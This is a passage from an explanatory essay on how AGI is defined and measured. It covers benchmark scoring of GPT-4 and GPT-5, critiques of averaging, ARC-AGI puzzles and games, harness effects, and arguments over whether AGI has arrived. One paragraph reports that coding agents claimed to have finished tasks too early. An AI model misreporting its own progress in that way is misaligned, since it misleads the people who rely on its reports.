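Each domain's ten points are split among narrower abilities, most worth one to four points. General knowledge, for example, consists of commonsense, science, social science, history and culture, at two points each. A model gets both science points if it earns the top mark in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. The top mark often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among test-takers.

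Other abilities have other pass marks:

- Writing earns its three points with a mark of 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school.
- Induction, or working out a hidden rule, uses Raven's matrices, a puzzle test in which the solver finds the missing piece of a pattern. A system below the 50th percentile of people gets nothing, one between the 50th and the 90th gets one point, and one at the 90th or above gets two. The testers do this once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions, for up to four points.
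- Avoiding hallucinations, meaning confident false answers, earns four points if the model hallucinates on fewer than 5 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and no points otherwise.
- Visual reasoning earns two points only if the system is proficient at every skill tested. The requirements include more than 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks, one of which is about reading the hands of a clock.

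These pass marks compare the machine with several groups of people, including the high-school students who sat an exam, the general population behind a percentile on Raven's matrices and, for quick production of ideas and words, "the typical well-educated adult". *A Definition of AGI* explains that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every part of the test, which is more than having a college degree. Many well-educated adults would therefore score below 100%. They would lose a point for generating short videos, which nobody can do without tools. The paper acknowledges that image and video generation has no exact human counterpart and includes it as a proxy for imagination.

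The pass marks also mean that a small change in performance can change the score by several points. A model that hallucinates on 5.1 per cent of the SimpleQA questions gets none of the four points, while one that hallucinates on 4.9 per cent gets all four, as many as it would get for full marks on both versions of Raven's matrices.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). They tested GPT-5 in the mode that automatically adjusts its reasoning time.

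| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, hidden rules, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
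| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Seeing, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total score of 58%. Its summary table listed 5 points for working memory, but the scores in its detailed table add up to 4 (2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combining the senses). The project's website gives the corrected total of 57%. In August 2026, the site still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no model released in 2026 had an official score. The paper called a score of 100% unlikely within a year of its publication.

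More than half of GPT-5's total comes from general knowledge, literacy and mathematics, the domains in which a model gains most from large amounts of training data. It scored zero on long-term memory storage. To test this domain, testers give the system a phone number, a cipher, a user's preferences or a 3,000-word story, then ask for the information in a new session after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience. Neither model passed any of these tests. *A Definition of AGI* compares the result to amnesia, because the model must relearn the context in every interaction.

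The total also depends on weighting the ten domains equally. If general knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20 per cent each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40 per cent equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If those three counted for 5 per cent each, it would score 48.5%. "A Definition of AGI" says other weightings could be reasonable but uses equal weights to favour breadth. Equal weights at least prevent anyone from choosing weights to suit a particular model.

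### What an average hides

Adding up points lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another, so a model could reach 90% with no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues point this out and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Fourati (2025) replaces the average in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, arguing that a measure of general intelligence should penalize imbalance because the weakest part limits what the whole can do, both in people and in complex machines.

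His tool is the generalized mean, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one:

M(p) = (the average of all sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the system's score in domain i, as a fraction of full marks, and p determines how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest scores. A system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another has an arithmetic mean of 50%, a geometric mean of 30% and a harmonic mean of 18%. If both scores were 50%, all three means would be 50%.

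Fourati's combined score is the average of M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. A single domain score of zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth. He used the paper's first version, in which the total was 58%. The last column of the table below repeats his calculation for GPT-5 with a floor of 1% instead.

| Type of mean | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with a floor of 1% |
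|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 27% | 58% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 52% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% | 39% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Combined score | 7% | 24% | 36% |

The same ten scores therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on the mean. The combined score of 24% falls between these extremes, but it owes a good deal to the floor. Raising the floor to 1 per cent lifts the combined score by half, from 24% to 36%, and leaves the arithmetic mean almost unchanged. Lowering it to one billionth would halve the geometric mean, from 16% to 8%. Fourati describes the floor as a safeguard for the calculation and as the smallest ability that a test could detect. However, the memory tests can't distinguish one millionth of a person's ability from one hundredth. They record a pass or a fail on a handful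 of tasks, and GPT-5 failed them all. (His text says that the geometric mean falls "near zero" for both models, but his own table gives GPT-5 16%.)

Small gains in the weakest domain also raise his measure sharply. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, to 61%, but its combined score would more than double, to about 55%. This fits his view that memory holds everything else back. But if the combined score is read as a measure of overall progress, it also implies that the successor covered nearly a third of the distance to AGI through better memory storage alone.

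Fourati compares his measure with outside tests to argue that it is the better one. GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard set of language-reasoning tasks. This is weak support, because he matches each model with a different test and there is no reason for the percentage of puzzles a model solves to equal a percentage of human abilities. A harder set of puzzles would have made a lower combined score look more accurate.

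It is also doubtful that a zero in one domain always makes a mind less general. A deaf woman with full marks in the other nine domains would have an arithmetic mean of 90%, but a geometric mean of 25% with Fourati's floor. Nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Being unable to store new memories limits a system much more than deafness limits a person, because so much other work depends on learning. That is a reason to give memory more weight, but the generalized mean penalizes every zero equally. Fourati leaves weights that reflect how tasks depend on one another for future work.

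The dispute over which mean to use does not affect which systems count as AGI. An arithmetic mean of 100% requires full marks in all ten domains, and a system with full marks also scores 100% on every other mean. The choice of mean does affect how far from AGI a system measures, which is what most people want to know when they read that GPT-5 scored 57%.

### Human tests and machine minds

A psychologist can learn a lot from a short test because human abilities are correlated. People who do well on Raven's matrices also tend to do well at school and in complicated jobs, so the psychologist can infer something about untested abilities from twenty minutes of puzzles. That inference relies on data about people, and a machine might solve the puzzles but be poor at everything they predict in humans.

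Hendrycks and colleagues accept this for reasoning tests. They write that the correlation with other abilities "does not necessarily hold for AI systems", and give this as a reason for the equal weights. They treat Raven's matrices as a measure of inductive reasoning alone. But the division into ten domains comes from the same correlations in people. If machine abilities group together differently, the ten domains could count one machine ability several times and miss another.

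A human test can also lose its meaning when a machine takes it. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They slow down when the word "red" is printed in blue, because they can't help reading it. This delay, called the Stroop effect, indicates how well a person suppresses a habit. To earn the point for naming things quickly, a system must show a Stroop effect of less than 90 milliseconds. A program that reads ink colour and text separately might have no delay at all, and that would reveal nothing about its fluency. In the speed domain, GPT-5 got no points for simple reaction time, partly because it was slow to process images and sound. Faster chips or a better connection might earn that point without any change to the model.

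Models may also have seen the tests, or very similar ones, in training. Companies sometimes train on such material to raise their scores. *A Definition of AGI* therefore asks testers to reword questions and try similar ones, and it treats most of its benchmarks as evidence about an ability rather than as equivalent to it. It specifies tasks and gives examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This protects the definition if developers learn to beat a particular benchmark, but two graders can reach different totals for the same model, which the paper accepts.

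### Why the tests exclude outside tools

The framework requires testers to switch off external tools such as web search for many of its tests, including those of memory and arithmetic. Search stays on for a set of questions about current affairs, such as who the president is.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers often use a model's strengths to cover up its weaknesses, which can make a system look more general than it is. They call these workarounds "capability contortions". One example is pasting an entire set of documents into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, because the model can't learn the documents and keep them. Another is letting the model search for facts that it would otherwise get wrong. A long context is expensive, can overload the model's attention and, in their view, fails for work that builds on days or weeks of experience.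 They would accept a component as long-term memory if it kept adjusting the model's weights as the model gained experience.

Exams for people exclude notes for a similar reason, but it is harder to say what is inside a machine than what is inside a head. Suppose two assistants both remember a client's instructions for a year, one by changing its weights and the other by keeping a file of notes and reading it at the start of each session. The client may never notice a difference, but only the first would get credit for memory under the framework if testers counted the file as an external tool. Scoring them this way would mean judging them by their mechanism, which *Levels of AGI* advises against. Burnell and colleagues would rather leave a system's built-in tools on. If workarounds do fail after a few weeks, a test that runs that long would show it, so testers would not need to exclude them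 in advance.

### Intelligence as learning efficiency

Chollet thinks that a test of skill, however broad, measures the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that skill depends heavily on what a system already knows and how much it has practised. A developer with enough data, or enough human knowledge to build in, can bring a system to almost any level of skill, as the builders of chess machines did. The resulting score shows how much the developer put in but may show little about how well the system would cope with something new.

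He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. Three quantities determine this efficiency. Priors are what the system knows before it meets the task. Experience is the practice it gets. Generalization difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from those in practice. Simplified, his formula is:

intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

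The full version also weights the tasks and averages over different courses of training. If two systems become equally good at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. A system that has stopped learning scores badly no matter how much it knows. The formula is related to Legg and Hutter's because Chollet measures each quantity by the length of computer programs, and in general nobody can compute either one. The main difference is that Chollet considers only tasks that people can learn.

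To approximate the idea in practice, Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the left-hand grid into the right-hand one, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. The puzzles require only knowledge that young children have, about objects, counting, simple geometry and goals. He tried to keep priors and experience low and roughly equal for everyone, so that a score would mostly reflect the ability to generalize.

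But the test can't control how a model was trained beforehand. A company can generate a million similar puzzles and train a model on them, and the score won't show how much experience that took. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, keeps some puzzles private and publishes the cost per task. This makes it harder to raise a score by spending more, but it can't measure how much experience goes into training a large model.

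### From puzzles to games

The foundation has twice replaced its test with a harder one. ARC-AGI-2, launched in March 2025, keeps the grids but often combines several rules in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. A player has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that wins every level through long trial and error still scores low. The games are closer to Chollet's definition than the puzzles were because they measure learning as it happens.

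| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 (launch) | Best public models | Below 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | GPT-5, high setting | About 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | About 18% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
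| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The two GPT-5 figures are the ones Fourati cites, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro figure comes from Google's announcement of the model. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the foundation. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) at first listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the best model at launch, with 0.37%, but an April revision put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead.

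Gemini's results show that a high score on one test can imply little about performance on another. The model solved about three quarters of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but about a month later it scored under half a per cent on games that ordinary people can finish. Either it had learned something specific to grid puzzles, or exploring an unfamiliar game requires abilities that the puzzles don't test. In both cases, anyone who treated ARC-AGI-2 as a test for AGI would have overestimated the model.

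But the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to at least 62.7% in less than six months. The test was new and models had done very badly on it, so this is strong evidence that they improved at something it measures. It is weaker evidence that they now learn as efficiently as people, because after March 2026 every developer knew what kind of game to expect and could have trained its models on similar ones. Chollet's formula divides by this kind of experience, but his test doesn't measure it.

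### One model, two harnesses

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for the same model on the same day, each from a different harness, the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and the foundation treats this as the score to compare with other models. Astra scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a company use its own features, in this case OpenAI's tools for managing context. These tools affect what information the model has in front of it as a game goes on.

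The 37-point difference is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Astra on the figures that the foundation considers comparable. Which score describes Astra depends on what counts as the system. The 99.9% score may be the better guide for a customer who gets the model with OpenAI's software, while 62.7% is more informative for a researcher who wants to know whether the model itself has improved. The lower score also depends on a harness, though, and a neutral one may suit some models better than others. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably see the context tools as another contortion, since they help a model keep track of what it has learned without giving it a lasting memory.

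Even the higher score doesn't establish that Astra is AGI, and the foundation didn't claim that it does. The foundation also said that saturating the test, or scoring so high that the test can no longer tell systems apart, would not prove AGI. This follows from Chollet's own standard, which is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. One such task is enough to show that a system falls short, so passing any single test can't prove that it is AGI. Somebody may design a new task the following month, as the foundation did in March 2026. The standard stays the same when a new test is released, although this may look like moving the goalposts to a company that has just passed the old one.

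### The full range of the mind

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, reserves the term AGI for a system with virtually the full range of human cognitive abilities, because the human mind is the only general intelligence known to exist. His definition includes every task a human mind can do and requires a system to manage close to 100 per cent of them. This is a higher bar than his own colleagues set with "Competent AGI", which has to match only the median skilled adult and may fail at some tasks. Hassabis has pointed out that current models can win medals in mathematics contests and still make mistakes in simple arithmetic, and on his definition such a gap is a reason not to call them AGI.

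The full range of human abilities includes invention. In interviews, Hassabis has suggested giving a system only the knowledge that physicists had early in the twentieth century and seeing whether it arrives at relativity as Einstein did. Nearly every well-educated adult would fail this test. It therefore compares a system with the most original scientists in history rather than with people a tester could recruit, and a system could score 100% on Hendrycks's scale and still fail it. Hassabis can reply that Einstein had a human brain, so his discovery is within the range of the human mind. The test would also be hard to run, because developers would have to train a capable model entirely on text from before the discovery, and there is far less of that text than current models learn from.

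## The case that AGI already exists

Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Others, looking at the same models, say it arrived several years ago. They mostly accept that the models make the mistakes their critics describe, but think these only show that the first AGI is a poor one.

### A poor machine can still be general

The best-known statement of this view is an essay in the magazine Noema from 2023. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude already had the most important parts of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research there, is a computer scientist at Stanford. They found these models general in five ways:

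- Topics: the models learn from hundreds of gigabytes of text, on anything people have written about online.
- Tasks: they answer questions, summarize, translate, make decisions and call on other software to act.
- Modalities: they work with text and images, and some with sound, video or a robot's sensors.
- Languages: they converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between two even without example translations for that pair.
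- Instructability: they can attempt a new task from a description or a few examples.

The last of these, which researchers call in-context learning, matters most to the argument. Engineers built MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatment, and it could do nothing else. By contrast, a user can invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", and ask a language model for more, even if its designers never foresaw the request. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig see this as a real break between narrow and general systems, but they also say that general intelligence needs a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a single yes or no.

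Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable and had little memory, but it could repeat instructions and choose between them depending on a condition. This made it general-purpose, unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer. Later computers were far better, but people still call ENIAC the first of its kind. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to call the 2023 models the first of their kind too.

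The comparison works only if the models' flaws resemble ENIAC's. Turing gave generality an exact meaning for computers. A universal machine can do whatever any other computing machine can, once it has a description of that machine. With enough time and memory, a slow general-purpose computer can run any program that a fast one can. Nobody has proved anything similar about intelligence. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have applied universality to intelligence at all. A model that sometimes gets sums wrong may just need improvement, as ENIAC did, but one that cannot keep a new memory overnight lacks an ability that more time will not supply.

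In an exchange with Milan, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andrew Conner instead compares AGI to an "artificial general machine" that people in the nineteenth century might have waited for. Machines now dig far better than people and wash dishes about as well, but people still do much of the work of making clothes. There was no day when machines overtook people at mechanical work in general. If intelligence develops in the same way, there may never be a first AGI for later generations to recognize.

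### Why a machine's design might matter

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why people are reluctant to say that AGI is here: doubts about how to measure it, loyalty to another theory of intelligence, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economy. They accept much of the doubt about measurement. They divide criticisms based on other theories of intelligence into two kinds. A prescriptive criticism requires an AGI to be built in a certain way, for instance with explicit symbols and rules. They answer that passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should improve the test. An empirical criticism claims that a certain design will never work, and a system of that design would refute it by passing a well-made test.

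Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, compared their essay to a long line of breathless predictions, starting with Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that a summer's work could solve computer vision. This objection is weak because the essay describes systems that already existed, and other people's bad forecasts don't show that the description is wrong.

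The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that the way a system produces its answers is part of the evidence for whether it is intelligent. In principle, a large enough table could list a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any test of conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. Similarly, shoppers can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery grew on a tree, but they would look more closely if they knew that many people had been making convincing imitations.

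Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, and a definition that counts only capabilities can ignore it. The point about evidence is harder to dismiss. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say that passing a professional exam shows less about a model tuned to that exam's types of question than about a person. They also say that the models of 2023 were not qualified lawyers or doctors. It is reasonable to judge a machine by its behaviour, but we need a wider sample than we would from a person.

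### A standard that most people would fail

In February 2026, Nature published a Comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who between them work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Johnson, who wrote about the Comment for the University of California, they think people often confuse AGI with superintelligence. No individual knows everything or can solve every problem, yet we call people generally intelligent.

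Most people would fail the standard of being "at least as good as the median person at everything", which helps the case that AGI already exists. Half of all people are at or above the median for any one ability. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be at or above the median for all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is higher, but it is still below half unless the same people are in the top half for every ability.

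Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Another group at the University of California San Diego found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test chose GPT-4.5 over the actual person as the human 73% of the time. The second, expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and his co-authors say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

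This is a good argument against requiring an AGI to rediscover relativity, and a fair objection to the full score that *A Definition of AGI* requires. However, it applies only to tasks that most people can't do, and current models also fail at tasks that almost everyone can do. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) gives examples, including organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom and learning from more than about a week of experience. If a definition requires "almost all" tasks, an olympiad medal does not make up for these failures.

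The best defence may be David Duffy's comparison, on Daily Nous, between the models and people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who may not recall earlier conversations. He does not think such deficits take away general intelligence, which seems right about the patients. But someone who cannot form new memories usually needs a great deal of help to take up an unfamiliar job, so a definition based on work could reasonably give a different answer from one based on reasoning.

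The choice of reference population matters here too. The Comment compares a model with an individual person, who is ordinary at most things. Todd prefers to compare it with specialists in each task, a standard that no single person meets either. He uses this standard because he wants to know when AI could replace workers across the economy. Employers hire specialists, so a machine that only beats a random adult at accountancy won't replace accountants.

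The Comment also sets aside autonomy and embodiment. It accepts that language models don't form goals of their own, but compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could give accurate answers even though it spoke only when asked. Will Conner, another reader of Daily Nous, objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and adapting to feedback, and that the Oracle example assumes without argument that it doesn't. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must be "highly autonomous", so the Oracle would not qualify.

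The Comment's example on embodiment is the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Hawking had a body and acted through it with help, so the example shows only that intelligence doesn't require much movement. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) asks whether prediction and reward are enough for learning, or whether a machine also needs something like the older, messier bodily systems that shape what people learn.

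### Cowen on o3 and Ball on Claude Opus 4.5

Other writers have called a particular model AGI after using it. The economist Tyler Cowen did so when OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. "I think it is AGI, seriously", he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He told readers to ask the model lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and said that he knew AGI when he saw it. The next day he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics (quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?*, 2025). He admitted that simple questions could trick it, and said he didn't mind if others refused to call it AGI.

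Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called this argument "half-assed". It is hard to check because Cowen names no tasks and no pass mark, and someone who asked o3 different questions could honestly disagree. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the business-school professor Ethan Mollick said he didn't know whether o3 was AGI, but suggested the term "Jagged AGI" for a system that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, yet so unreliable that it often takes an expert to know where to trust it.

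Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thought that coding agents, above all Claude Opus 4.5, now met "some definitions" of AGI, and he called them "infant AGI". These agents are language models that operate a computer through typed commands. Ball based his view on his own work with them, and reports in Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents* that within a month they had helped him replicate three machine-learning papers, build a model that predicts US corn yields and automate his invoices. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra attributes a stronger claim to him, that Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition.

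Cotra disagreed, pointing out that Opus 4.5 could not run a profitable vending machine and that agents were worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. In her view, these weaknesses explain why agents did badly on long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts at single tasks. Ball's own account partly supports her. He found that agents said they had finished too early, so he made them write plans and list ways to check each feature before they began. A system that needs this much direction is useful but hard to call "highly autonomous". Philosophy of Computing's *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates* calls coding agents a much more compelling case for AGI than the one in Nature, but still puts AGI, as people typically understand it, a little way off.

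### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

People who think that AGI is here often say that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes this case. Chess was treated as a sign of intelligence until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then it mattered less. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam without convincing most people that it was intelligent, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. The article cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it. It also describes a thought experiment in which people in 1995 see today's systems, and most of them call the systems humanlike or better.

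*AGI is here*, a forum post from February 2026, uses a similar thought experiment. It describes what AGI would have meant to its author in 2018, including novel reasoning, planning and achieving goals, and concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 qualify. Both depend on a guess about what people would have said, made by someone who has already seen the new systems.

Definitions written at the time are better evidence, and they don't support the charge. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book says that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term". Legg and Hutter's formula, from the same year, has no threshold. The early definitions that did set a recognizable standard, Gubrud's and Nilsson's, required machines that could take over a very wide range of human work. No system in 2026 meets either one. The public may well have expected less, but these authors did not agree on a testable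 definition and then withdraw it when a machine met it.

Dropping a test is also different from raising a standard. A test is meant to indicate some ability, so it is reasonable to drop it after finding that a system can pass without that ability. Demanding more of the same ability only because a machine now has enough of it is more suspect. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the objection to the test came before a machine passed it.

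Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test in 2005, twenty years before GPT-4.5's result. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distrust it, noting that older chatbots sometimes fooled judges by changing the subject and repeating a prepared passage, and that people tend to assume that anything fluent is intelligent. Problems with IQ tests also appeared early. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests but could only answer certain types of question. Chess is a harder case for sceptics. Newell and Good had expected a great deal of a winning program, and researchers mostly learned from the machines' success that chess was a bad measure. They still had good reason to drop it, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

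Some people have raised the standard for AGI. Chen and his co-authors complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual person. Hassabis's relativity test fits this description, although he can say that he always meant the full range of the human mind. But most recent definitions have also lowered the standard by leaving out physical work, which Gubrud and Nilsson included. In their podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), Bender and Hanna accused the Noema essay of "moving goalposts".

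It can also be too easy for sceptics to avoid the charge of moving the goalposts. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, called that score a "conclusive disconfirmation" of Cowen's claim. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77.1% on the same benchmark. The post's author had said beforehand that a human-level score wouldn't show that a system was AGI, so the standard had not changed. But someone who uses only tests that can count against a system, but not in its favour, never has to concede that it is AGI. A commenter on Milan's post took more of a risk by suggesting a test that might count in a system's favour: replacing a journalist, research assistant or paralegal with no more supervision than a person in that job would need.

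### From "general" to "AGI"

The writer Robin Sloan makes the central argument in a passage Willison (2026) quotes: "The key word in Artificial General Intelligence is General." Developers trained systems such as AlphaGo for one purpose each, whereas language models turned out to be capable of a vast range of things. Sloan concludes that AGI is here, although we will never know exactly when it arrived.

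Sloan is right that the term was coined to mark a contrast with narrow AI, and a language model is clearly not narrow. But "not narrow" means only that a system can do many kinds of task, not that it does them well. Calling a language model AGI on that basis therefore relaxes the required level of performance, p, which is one of the five choices in a definition. Todd suggests that GPT-2, a 2019 model that often failed to keep a paragraph coherent, was perhaps already general but weak. If generality were enough, GPT-2 might have been AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig avoid this result by requiring the system to perform "competently", so they need a standard of competence, which the word "general" doesn't provide. *Levels of AGI* separates generality from performance by calling general but weak systems "Emerging AGI".

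They also limit the tasks, T, to information tasks that people can pose and answer in ordinary language and whose results they can measure. This leaves out much of what a manager or a teacher does. The Nature Comment instead lowers the coverage, c, by allowing a system to fail at some things that nearly everyone can do, and it drops the autonomy condition. Its p is high because it requires expert performance in several fields.

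The other reply to Sloan is that early writers also expected a general system to learn. Goertzel's definition includes learning to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created, and Nilsson wanted teachable systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs. In-context learning partly meets this expectation, because a language model can start a new task from written instructions, without the reprogramming that Watson needed. But a new employee also learns from months of mistakes, complaints and odd cases that nobody wrote down. The models that Cotra and Todd describe could not accumulate experience in this way, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. The objection would not apply to a later system that could.

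Chen and his co-authors don't think that slow learning counts against a system, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain strength plays just as well as one who needed only one. That is true of chess, where both players have finished learning. The argument is less convincing for general intelligence, because a general system keeps facing new tasks, and under Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

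Whether to call current systems AGI also depends on what people will infer from the term. Cowen wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", and Ball observed that the world was mostly unchanged. Todd calls the claim that AGI is here "rhetorically deflationary", because people who had heard that AGI would transform the economy may decide that the warnings were exaggerated. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig feared that denying AGI would delay discussion of who benefits from it and who is harmed. Neither side offers evidence of how the public reacts to the term.

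## The case for dropping or replacing the term

If people draw opposite conclusions from the claim that AGI is here, one remedy is to stop using the term. Some critics would drop it because they think general intelligence is an incoherent idea. Others think the idea was useful when AI was far from it but stops being useful as AI gets close. Still others object that definitions of AGI conceal choices about what is worth building. These reasons are independent, so someone who finds AGI a coherent idea can still think the word does more harm than good.

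### Can any machine do everything?

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher who wrote a short book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, asks in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025) what it would mean for AGI to do "everything". He writes that if "everything" means solving every possible problem in a fixed time, the no-free-lunch theorem makes AGI impossible.

Several theorems are called "no free lunch" theorems. The best known concerns a program that learns from examples and then predicts cases it has not seen. Suppose four objects each carry a hidden label, 0 or 1, and the program sees the first two labels. The other two could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If the program guesses 00, it gets two, one, one or none right, which averages one out of two. Every other guess has the same average. If all the possibilities are equally likely, no program can do better on average than random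 guessing.

David Wolpert published the general result in 1996:

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

- d is the set of examples that the learner has seen.
- A and B are any two learning algorithms.
- Φ is the learner's error on cases outside d.
- E is the average over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) describes another form of the theorem, which doesn't involve averaging. No learner can succeed on every learnable task, because each one fails at some tasks that other learners master. This form does support Togelius's claim about every possible problem. But it applies to people as much as to machines, and no definition of AGI described so far requires success at every possible task. Even Hassabis requires only that a system can do what human minds can do.

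The averaging theorem would count against a more modest AGI only if real tasks were as patternless as the four labels. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real data have much more structure. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and fed them to neural networks designed to recognize pictures. The networks found patterns that carried over to unseen cases, although the tables had no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues' explanation is that real data tend to have short descriptions and neural networks favour simple patterns. One learner can therefore do well in many unrelated fields.

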